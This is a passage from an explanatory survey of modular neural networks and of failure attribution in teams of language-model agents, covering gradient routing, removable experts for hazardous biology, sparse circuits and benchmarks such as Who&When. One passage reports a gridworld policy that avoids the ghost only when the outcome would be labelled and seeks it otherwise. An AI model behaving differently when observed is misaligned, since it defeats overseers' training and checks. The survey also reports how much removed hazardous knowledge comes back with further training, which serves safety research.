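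Modules like these would make it easy to identify which part of a network made a given move, which is half of failure attribution. If the program steps left into an obstacle, the module for left and right made that move. Someone would still have to work out whether that step was the mistake or whether an earlier one had left the program with no safe move. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and the team damaged modules instead of repairing them.

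The team found a real fault in a network that plays the video game Pong. The network relied heavily on the position of the opponent's paddle, which works only because that opponent always follows the ball. The simpler network made this fault visible, but the team fixed it by removing the input and retraining the whole network, with a minor loss in performance.

### Choosing which weights an example can change

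The distance penalty lets training decide what the modules are. With gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, a person decides in advance which weights each kind of data can change. In its simplest form, it adds one factor to the ordinary update rule:

Δw_i = α m_i (z − P) ∂P/∂w_i

The mask m_i is 1 if the example may change weight i and 0 if it may not.

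Suppose a network's prediction for a biology question is g + r, where g is a general weight and r is a removable one. Both start at 0.2, so the prediction is 0.4. The right answer is 1, so the error is 0.6. With a step size of 0.25, ordinary training raises both weights by 0.15, to 0.35. If an engineer then deletes r, the prediction is 0.35 rather than g's original 0.2, because g has also learned some biology. If a mask instead multiplies g's update by 0 and r's by 1, only r rises to 0.35. Deleting r then leaves a prediction of 0.2, the same as g gave before this example.

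Leaving biology out of the training data would protect g just as well if every biology example were labelled, but routing works better when some are not. Suppose the labelled examples have raised r to 0.8, so that the prediction is 1. An unlabelled biology example then produces no error, and g stays at 0.2. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. A model trained on filtered data has no r, so the same example produces an error of 0.8 and raises g.

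Their method separated knowledge less cleanly in a language model with 0.7 billion weights. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the model's loss, its average error in predicting text, by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text, so the damage was not limited to biology. They then trained the model briefly on ordinary text to restore it, and on two biology examples to see how easily the knowledge came back. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

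Cloud and colleagues also routed gradients in a program that takes many steps around a 5 × 5 grid. It should go to a diamond and not to a ghost, but only some training episodes have a label for which one it reached. The network has a diamond expert, a ghost expert and a gate that mixes their outputs. After a labelled episode, training updates only one of the two experts, the one for the square that the program reached. Training uses a policy-gradient method, as AlphaGo's did, so it does not identify which step mattered. Gradient routing solves the structural problem by assigning credit to a component that a person has already named.

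With labels for 5 per cent of episodes, the diamond expert did about as well as other methods did with six times as many labels. A network trained without routing learned to avoid the ghost when the outcome would have a label and to seek out nearby ghosts when it would not. The repair worked because the diamond expert could still navigate on its own. Cloud and colleagues point out that a policy with a part removed will not always behave coherently.

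### What remains after a module is gone

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues made removal less damaging in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They mask each weight's gradient, as in the example with g and r, whereas the original method blocks gradients at the outputs of neurons and disturbs other weights more. They also switch off the removable part while the model trains on text known to be general, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.

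Researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer for biology. After they removed the reserved parts, the model was worse at biology than models of the same general ability that had been trained on filtered data. Reaching a given level of general ability took about 5 per cent more computation than ordinary training.

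Further training can restore removed knowledge. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to return to an ordinary model's level, the same number as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model treated with RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal representation of an unwanted subject, needed only 13 million.

The team measured absorption in a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the removable subject. The remaining weights learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would from about 965,000. This leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

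One model can have several removable modules. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added four modules to a shared core, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each one on or off, so a single training run produces 16 versions of the model. Switching on all four together left the model's performance on virology unchanged.

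The score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a test on children's stories, topics with their module switched on scored 0.95. One topic scored 0.61 with its module switched off, and a model that had never seen that topic scored 0.65, because a model can learn most of the same language from other stories. When half of the training data for the four real subjects was unlabeled, removed subjects scored 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with filtering.

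Removal continued to match filtering closely in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, although the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

### Experts that a developer can remove or swap

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. These experts look like modules, but in a standard model they tend to specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation, so almost any task uses most of them.

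In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) changed the router so that all the tokens in a document must choose from the same pool of experts. Documents usually stay on one subject, so groups of experts came to specialise in subjects such as health or politics without anyone labelling the documents. The model has 14 billion weights and 128 experts per layer. With only the most relevant quarter of its experts, it scored about 1 percentage point lower on tests in a given subject, while a standard model scored about 10 points lower. With an eighth, it scored about 3 points lower and the standard model about 15. The full model scored within two points of the standard one on all five sets of benchmarks, though slightly lower on four.

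The same team tried something close to a mechanic's repair. They took out 32 experts, trained them further on their own and put them back. The full model improved, but less than the 32 experts did when used alone. This preliminary test doesn't settle whether the model got worse at anything else.

Developers can also add removable experts to an existing model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with three models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. The largest, Qwen3.5, has about 35 billion weights. In each layer, they copied the eight experts that the model used most for hazardous biology text relative to general text. They weakened the originals, then trained the model so that biology text changed only the copies and the model had to process general text without them.

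The main test was a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25 per cent.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Hazardous biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts removed | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| New experts removed, then RMU | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| New experts put back after RMU | 80.8% | 80.1% |

Much of the knowledge remained in the rest of the network after the team removed the experts, so they needed RMU to suppress it. But the experts still mattered, because putting them back restored almost the whole score. In Intern-S2, another of the models, removing the experts lowered the biology score from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent, while removing the same number of other experts at random left it at 78.9.

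The side effects were mostly on nearby subjects. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15 per cent of the general-knowledge test but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the drop in score across the three models. The repair was therefore not local enough for someone who wants a safe model that is still good at medicine.

The removal survived further training on ordinary instructions when Jin and colleagues put the removable experts back for the training and took them out again afterwards. Qwen3.5's biology score rose only to 42.8 per cent, whereas a model treated with RMU alone went from 44.1 to 78.3. When they trained the stripped model directly, its score rose to 63.0 per cent. Someone who downloads a stripped model doesn't have the missing experts, so 63.0 per cent is a better guide to what could happen after release.

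### Networks made almost entirely of zeros

Removable modules can still be hard to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) aimed for parts small enough to explain completely. They trained language models on Python code and, after every update, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

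The researchers tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a piece of text in code with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected neurons and channels, that could still do the task when everything else stayed at its average value. These circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

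The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit's four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person can check everywhere a change to them could have an effect.

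Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. If the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, two brackets give an average of 0.1 after 20 tokens but only 0.01 after 200. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would use too few closing brackets on long nested lists, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment made the model use too many. Ordinary models of similar ability also made mistakes on the long lists.

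David Wu's idea that KataGo miscounts the liberties of rings is still a conjecture, but here the team traced a counting fault to particular channels and predicted when it would appear. They used this to cause failures but did not report a repair, such as replacing the average with a true count.

Making a model sparser gives simpler circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging the model without adding non-zero weights improves both the circuits and the predictions. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Even the simple circuits each took about a day of a researcher's time.

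A sparse model might still help people understand an ordinary one. The team trained the two together, with small add-on networks that translate between their internal values. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark rather than a double one. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could each be explained separately, unlike in ordinary models.

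### One module for each class

In 2020, Pan and Rajan split an already trained classifier into one module per class, without changing how it was trained. Each module judges only whether an input belongs to its class. Their laboratory's summary, *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), reports that people could reuse and swap the modules without retraining, and that the modules together matched the original network's accuracy. The group later extended the method to image and language networks, including a translation model that gains a new language when someone adds a module.

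*Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021) tested nine combinations of dataset and image classifier, and splitting the network reduced accuracy in every case. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that image classifiers often do not split cleanly by class.

The laboratory argues that an engineer can trace a faulty behaviour to a module and replace that module. This is harder when each module corresponds to a class, because knowing which answer was wrong doesn't show which step caused the error. Suppose a network labels a picture of an aeroplane as a bird because the aeroplane module gives it 0.4 and the bird module gives it 0.6. Either module could be at fault, or both could depend on the same mistake about blue backgrounds. An engineer could correct the label with a new aeroplane module that gives the picture 0.7. But if the new module comes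 from a network whose scores are generally higher, the repaired network may also start labelling birds as aeroplanes.

*DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024), which separates classes during training, acknowledges that making a module from a stronger model compatible with a weaker one takes extra work. One solution is to run the weaker model and the new module in parallel and use the new module's output for the class it handles. This bypasses the old part without removing it.

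### Naming, changing and predicting

To repair a part, a person has to know what it does, change it without changing the rest, and predict the result. The methods meet these conditions to different degrees and in models of very different sizes.

| Method | Name the part | Change it alone | Predict the effect | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance penalty | By direction of movement | Mostly | Roughly, when disabling it | Two hidden layers of 32 neurons |
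| Gradient routing | By subject, in advance | By removing it | For the subject as a whole | 5 billion weights |
| Shared pools of experts | By subject, after training | One preliminary swap | For keeping or dropping a subject | 14 billion weights |
| Added experts | By subject, in advance | Only with changes elsewhere | Partly, since nearby subjects suffer | About 35 billion weights |
| Sparse weights | Often, down to one connection | In tests, but not as a repair | Yes, including some failures | Tens of millions of non-zero weights |
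| One module per class | By answer | If the replacement is compatible | Only if scores are comparable | Image classifiers and translation models |

In the larger models, each part that people can name covers a whole subject. That is enough when a model knows something it shouldn't, because removing the module fixes the fault. It helps much less when the model should know the subject but has one thing wrong. In an 800-million-weight model that Roland and colleagues trained, each removable module has 49 million weights of its own. An engineer who traced a wrong answer to the virology module would still have to search all those weights for the mistake, because the module isn't divided any further.

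## Teams of language-model agents: finding the step that caused a failure

The parts of a team of language-model agents are even larger than a model's virology module, but they communicate in ordinary text. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions and tools, such as a web browser, and all the agents can run on the same underlying model. Typically, an orchestrator plans and assigns the work, one agent searches the web, and others calculate, write code or check results. A log records every message and its sender.

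These teams seem to meet the fourth premise of the argument about repair better than any network discussed so far. The parts have names that describe their jobs, anyone can read what they pass on, and an engineer can rewrite one agent's instructions without changing the others. If interpretable parts make failures traceable, failure attribution should be easy here. There are also many failures to study. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 380 runs of three agent systems on research questions and software repairs, 220 of which failed.

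### Two definitions of the responsible step

Suppose a team has to work out the cost of three museum tickets:

1. The Planner asks for the current ticket price.
2. The Searcher reports €14, which comes from last year's web page. The price is now €16.
3. The Calculator multiplies €14 by three and gets €42.
4. The Checker, whose job is to compare every figure with an up-to-date source, approves the result.
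5. The Writer, which has no tools, submits €42. The right answer is €48.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, blame the earliest error whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as

i\* = min { i : Z(τ⁽ⁱ⁾) = 0 }

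where τ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the run that would have followed if step i had been right, and Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Correcting the Searcher's price would have led to €48. Correcting the Checker's approval would have worked too, but the Searcher's error came first, so this definition blames step 2.

Chen and colleagues instead blame the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. After step 2, the Checker could still have caught the old price. Once the Checker approved the result in step 4, no later agent could have noticed the mistake, so this definition blames step 4. Blame moves to a later agent only if that agent was responsible for catching the mistake.

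Neither definition measures how much each step reduced the team's chance of success. Suppose the Searcher finds the right price 90% of the time, the Checker catches a fraction c of wrong prices, and nothing else goes wrong. The chance of success is 0.9 + 0.1c before step 2, c after the Searcher returns a wrong price, and zero after the Checker approves that price.

| Checker catches | Chance before step 2 | Chance after step 2 | Chance after step 4 | Lost at step 2 | Lost at step 4 |
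|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of wrong prices | 98% | 80% | 0% | 18 points | 80 points |
| 10% of wrong prices | 91% | 10% | 0% | 81 points | 10 points |

Each step's loss is its advantage, in the sense used for AlphaGo's moves. Most of the loss occurs at step 4 if the Checker is good and at step 2 if it is poor. In both cases, the Searcher is at fault under the first definition and the Checker is at fault under the second.

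Each definition also requires a judgement that can't be made from the log alone. Asking for a price with a date attached might also have prevented the failure, so under the first definition the Planner is responsible unless someone decides that its request was not an error. Under the second definition, the result can depend on chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so in another run from step 4 the Writer might question the figure. Assigning responsibility by role avoids this problem, but only if people agree on what each agent was supposed to check.

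### When several steps share the blame

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real log in which any of three steps could be blamed for the failure. The task was to find the missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The correct answer was a backtick, but the team answered "k". At step 8, the web-search agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. At step 9, the orchestrator passed them on without checking them. At step 12, a third agent made up a solution based on them.

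Wang and colleagues judge that correcting step 8 or step 9 would have improved the answer without fully fixing it. When no single correction is enough, they blame the step whose correction reduces the failure most, and here they chose step 12. To measure the reduction, a language model corrects all the steps up to a given point and predicts the outcome, and a program scores how similar that outcome is to the right answer. A step's contribution is how much this score rises when the model corrects that step as well as the ones before it.

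That calculation favours late steps. If the team needed both complete definitions and a sound solution, the score would rise mainly once it had both, so the later step would get most of the credit. The two caption repairs that worked only together raised the same problem.

Experts also disagree about which step to blame. In Chen and colleagues' project, experts first labelled the failures independently. Their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they agreed, so the final labels look more definite than their first opinions were.

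Some newer benchmarks allow a failure to have more than one cause. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent teams, reports that MP-Bench has 289 failure logs whose labels can cover several steps, though most attribution methods still assume one cause. Aegis-Bench has more than 9,000 logs, which may each contain several faulty agents and several types of error. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on Aegis-Bench, and it scored 86.5 out of 100 for naming the faulty agents but only 31.8 for matching agents to their errors.

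### The Who&When benchmark

Who&When, by Zhang and colleagues, was the first benchmark for this task and is still the most widely used. It has 184 failure logs from 127 agent systems, and each log is labeled with the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason. A program assembled the team in 126 of the logs, which average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from hand-designed systems such as Magentic-One and average 51.6 steps.

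Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the error:

- The model reads the whole log at once and names an agent and a step.
- The model reads one step at a time and stops when it judges that the decisive error has occurred.
- The model decides which half of the log contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on.

The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for naming the agent and 14.2 per cent for finding the step. Liao and colleagues report that random guessing finds the step in 19.1 per cent of the shorter logs and 4.2 per cent of the longer ones, so the models were hardly better than chance at finding it. Naming the agent is easier because a team has only a few agents, and a method can name the right one while pointing to the wrong message.

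The halving method found a faulty part among eight in three readings, but only because every reading was reliable. A language model has to judge from the text whether a conversation has already gone wrong. To find one step among 64, it must choose the correct half six times in a row. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, it will find the step in only about 26 per cent of logs (0.8⁶).

The labels record what experts thought would have happened if a step had been corrected. Nobody corrected each step and ran the team again to establish them, so a method that disagrees with a label may occasionally be right.

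### Results in 2026

Accuracy on Who&When has risen greatly since 2025. The table shows the share of logs in which each method found the labelled step.

| Method | Shorter logs | Longer logs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log at once | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| CHIEF, the best earlier method in Liao and colleagues' comparison | 45.6% | 29.3% |
| Liao and colleagues, using GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
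| Wang and colleagues, best model for each group, with the right answer supplied | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, asked directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, asked directly | 46.0% | 39.3% |

Liao and colleagues' method starts from the message where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer. It traces back through the messages that supplied the information, then works forwards, marking where a mistake enters, where agents pass it on and where it is corrected. It also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and a language model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

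On the shorter logs, accuracy fell from 50.0 to 33.3 per cent without the search for loops, and to 13.5 per cent without the tracing of mistakes. The NTSB also traced a mistake back to its source in Uber's log, but there each stage passed on a class, a position and a path. Here, a language model has to infer which earlier message an agent relied on.

The last two rows of the table come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Current models with no special method did about as well as the elaborate procedures built on older models. The paper's percentages imply test sets of only 63 shorter and 28 longer logs, so 39.3 per cent is 11 of the 28 longer logs. One more correct answer on those logs would add 3.6 points, so the order of the best rows means little. Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1 per cent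 of the longer logs but the right step in only 35.7 per cent.

All five of the large commercial models that Zheng and colleagues tested were better than all seven small ones at finding the step that caused a failure. On the shorter logs, the large models found it 43 to 52 per cent of the time and the small ones 8 to 22 per cent, so more capable models do seem to help. Zheng and colleagues conclude that accuracy doesn't rise consistently with a model's size or ability, which is true among the small models, where a Qwen model with half a billion weights beat one with seven billion on the shorter logs.

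A detector trained for the task can do much better on failures like those it was trained on. Jiang and colleagues' detector found the step in 63.3 per cent of test logs from the same collection as its training data, but in only 20.1 per cent of logs from Who&When, which it had not trained on. Its scores were still useful to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which found the step in 22.3 per cent of the logs without them and 43.5 per cent with them.

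### What fuller records add

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it read. If the Searcher reports an outdated price, an engineer needs to know whether its instructions asked for the current price and what the web page contained. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21 per cent of the failures in Who&When can't be reliably attributed from the agents' outputs alone.

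Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, records the instructions, inputs, tool results and design of each system. They gave the same attribution method different amounts of this information:

| Record | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system design, without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs, without system design | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

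Adding the inputs to the outputs raises step accuracy by 6 points, and adding the design raises it by 2. Adding both raises it by 13, more than the two separate gains combined. An agent's input probably makes more sense to someone who also knows what the agent was supposed to do with it.

TraceElephant also lets a method rerun the original system. Chen and colleagues had a model propose candidate steps, then restarted the system from those points to check what would have happened. This raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. All these figures are from tests in which the method was given the right answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy was 26.1 per cent from the record alone and 27.6 per cent with reruns.

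The method missed the labelled step in two out of three failures even when it had a complete record, a working copy of the system and the right answer, so missing information is only part of the difficulty. Newer models might do better with the same records, since Chen and colleagues' tests used models from 2025 and earlier.

### Reading the failing step from inside a model

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a model that names the wrong step still represents the right one internally. They fed each log through a small open model and saved its internal values at the end of every step. They trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those values, to score the failing step above the others. With the seven-billion-weight Qwen model, the probe found the step in 47.6 per cent of the shorter logs, while the best of three prompting methods found it in 14.3 per cent. On the longer logs,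 the figures were 28.6 and 7.1 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, but the comparison is uneven because only the probe was trained on logs with the failing step marked. The probe may have learned patterns in those labels, for instance that failing steps tend to come early or belong to a certain kind of agent. A probe trained only on each step's position and the agent's name would show how much of the accuracy comes from such patterns.

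An intervention gives better evidence that the model can use the information. The researchers identified one group of attention heads that tend to focus on the failing step and another group that strongly influence the answer. While the model was answering, a program took a vote among the first group and added the result to the second group's values. The Qwen model then named the right step in 30.2 per cent of the shorter logs, about twice as often as with the best prompt. As before, finding the first group required labelled examples.

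On the longer logs, adjusting a few heads made the same model better at naming the right step, which it did in 10.7 per cent of cases, but worse at naming the agent. It named the right agent in 32.1 per cent of cases, compared with 64.3 per cent for the best prompt.

### From a diagnosis to a repair

Identifying the step that caused a failure is useful if it leads to a repair, but most benchmarks don't measure whether it does. Qi and colleagues compare eight datasets, all of which test whether a method locates or classifies the error, not whether the team succeeds afterwards. Fewer than half of the 29 attribution methods in the same survey support a repair. One that does, DoVer, treats a diagnosis from the log as a guess and tests it by changing the suspected step, running the team again and comparing the outcomes.

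Repairs can succeed even when a method scores low on naming the step. In the museum example, an engineer who blamed the Checker would be wrong by Who&When's definition, but changing the Checker's approval to a rejection could still save the run. Similarly, ROME's edits to a language model's facts often succeeded in layers where the fact did not appear to be stored.

A correct diagnosis may also lead to a bad repair, as it did with the router in Yoon and Kim's customer-service agent. Changing €14 to €16 in the log fixes one run but doesn't change the Searcher. To prevent the next failure, an engineer might tell the Searcher to use only pages with a recent date. This instruction applies to every later task, so it could make the Searcher reject a correct page that has no date. To test whether the repair is local, the engineer has to run the team on many tasks that it completed successfully before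 the repair.

### One score for a whole attempt

Developers face the same question when they train agents: which steps should become more likely, and which less? A common method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), avoids the question by giving every step in an attempt the same score. The model attempts a task several times, a program gives each attempt a reward r, and the score of attempt i is

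A_i = (r_i − mean of all r) / standard deviation of all r

Suppose a team makes four attempts at the museum task and one succeeds, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is

√((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4) = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433

The successful attempt scores 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each failed attempt scores −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes every token in the successful attempt more likely and every token in the failed attempts less likely. This is a policy-gradient method, like the one that lowered the probability of every move AlphaGo made in a lost game.

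In the failed attempt described earlier, the Calculator multiplied correctly but still gets −0.58, the same as the Searcher. Suppose that in the successful attempt the Searcher again used last year's page, but the Checker caught the mistake. The Searcher's error then gets 1.73, so training makes that error more likely.

Some of this cancels out because the four scores add up to zero, so a first message that is identical in every attempt has almost no net effect on training if the attempts are equally long. If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. But the Searcher's mistake cancels out only if it also appears in enough failed attempts, and longer tasks have more steps whose scores depend on luck.

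The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes a setting where agents repairing software averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per attempt. If one wrong tool call at turn 3 ruins a 64-turn attempt, the 61 later turns get the same penalty, even if they were sensible.

### Scoring single steps

The most direct alternative is to restart the task several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, and compare how often the team succeeds. In the museum example with a good Checker, enough restarts would show the chance of success falling from 98 to 80 per cent at step 2 and from 80 per cent to zero at step 4. Training could then penalise each step by how much it lowered the chance of success.

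Restarts take a lot of computation. If an attempt has 64 turns and the agents restart four times from each one, they have to take about 8,000 extra turns to score that attempt, since each restart has 32 turns left on average. Some steps also can't be repeated safely, such as sending an email or deleting a file (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*).

A restart also has to restore everything that affected the original run. Feeding the same text back into a model does not restore a website, a database or even the model's exact internal state. *From Reasoning to Agentic* proves that a log that omits these conditions may not be enough to determine whether a step helped or harmed.

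Two imaginary agents illustrate the proof. Each searches the web in half of its attempts, relies on its notes in the other half, and always succeeds. The first agent searches only when prices have changed overnight. On those days its notes would have failed, while on other days either choice would have worked. It would therefore succeed every time if it always searched and half the time if it always used its notes, so searching is better by 50 percentage points.

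The second agent searches only when the website is up. Its notes would also have worked on those days, but a search would have failed when the site was down, so for this agent searching is 50 points worse than using its notes. If the logs don't record the price changes or the state of the website, the two agents' logs are identical, and no method that uses only the logs can tell the agents apart.

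Other methods estimate a step's contribution without restarting:

- A process reward model is a separate network that learns to score each step. It needs examples of good and bad steps, which are costly to collect for agents.
- Hindsight methods look at a finished attempt and estimate what would have happened if a step had been different.
- Shapley values average a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. If two repairs fix 20 captions together and none separately, each gets credit for ten.

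*From Reasoning to Agentic* covers 69 papers up to July 2026 but doesn't rank their methods by how much they improve performance, because the experiments differ too much. The improvement also depends on where the step scores come from, as the earlier comparison between a separate decision model and a simple rule showed.

Oh and colleagues get step scores from models that already exist. They compare a model that has been through reinforcement learning with the reference version it started from:

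advantage of action a in situation s = β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to the action, and β is the strength of a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the reference. If training raised an action's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, its advantage is β log 3, or about 1.1β, while a drop from 0.4 to 0.1 gives an advantage of about −1.4β. Oh and colleagues prove that the formula is exact if training has found the best possible policy under that penalty, but nobody can check whether it has for most released models.

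They used the scores to choose among eight attempts at each task, without any further training. Across four benchmarks, this raised the average success rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 54.7 per cent, for a random choice, to 62.1 per cent. Always choosing the best attempt would have given 67.5 per cent. Most of the gain came from a shopping task, where success rose from 26.4 to 42.0 per cent. On another benchmark, the chosen attempts succeeded in 91.8 per cent of tasks, less than the 94.8 per cent that the model achieved in one attempt by always taking its most likely next token. Making eight attempts also takes about eight times as much computation as making one, and choosing among them does not correct the agent's faults.

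The quality of the scores depends on the reference model. In a small test with the puzzle game Sokoban, Oh and colleagues trained an agent themselves, so they knew which version it had started from. Their method picked a successful attempt for all 64 starting positions when it used that version as the reference, but it was only 4.1 percentage points better than a random choice when it used a related model instead. Companies rarely release the intermediate versions of their models, so outsiders usually have to use a substitute.

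The same scores can be used to find a failing step in a log by picking the step with the lowest score. On Who&When's longer logs, this method did nearly as well as AgenTracer, a model trained specifically for failure attribution.

Teams add a further difficulty, because changing one agent's behaviour changes what the others do next. If training makes the Searcher more careful, the Checker sees fewer wrong prices and has less chance to learn to catch them. Of the 56 main credit-assignment methods in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, only four are for teams of agents.
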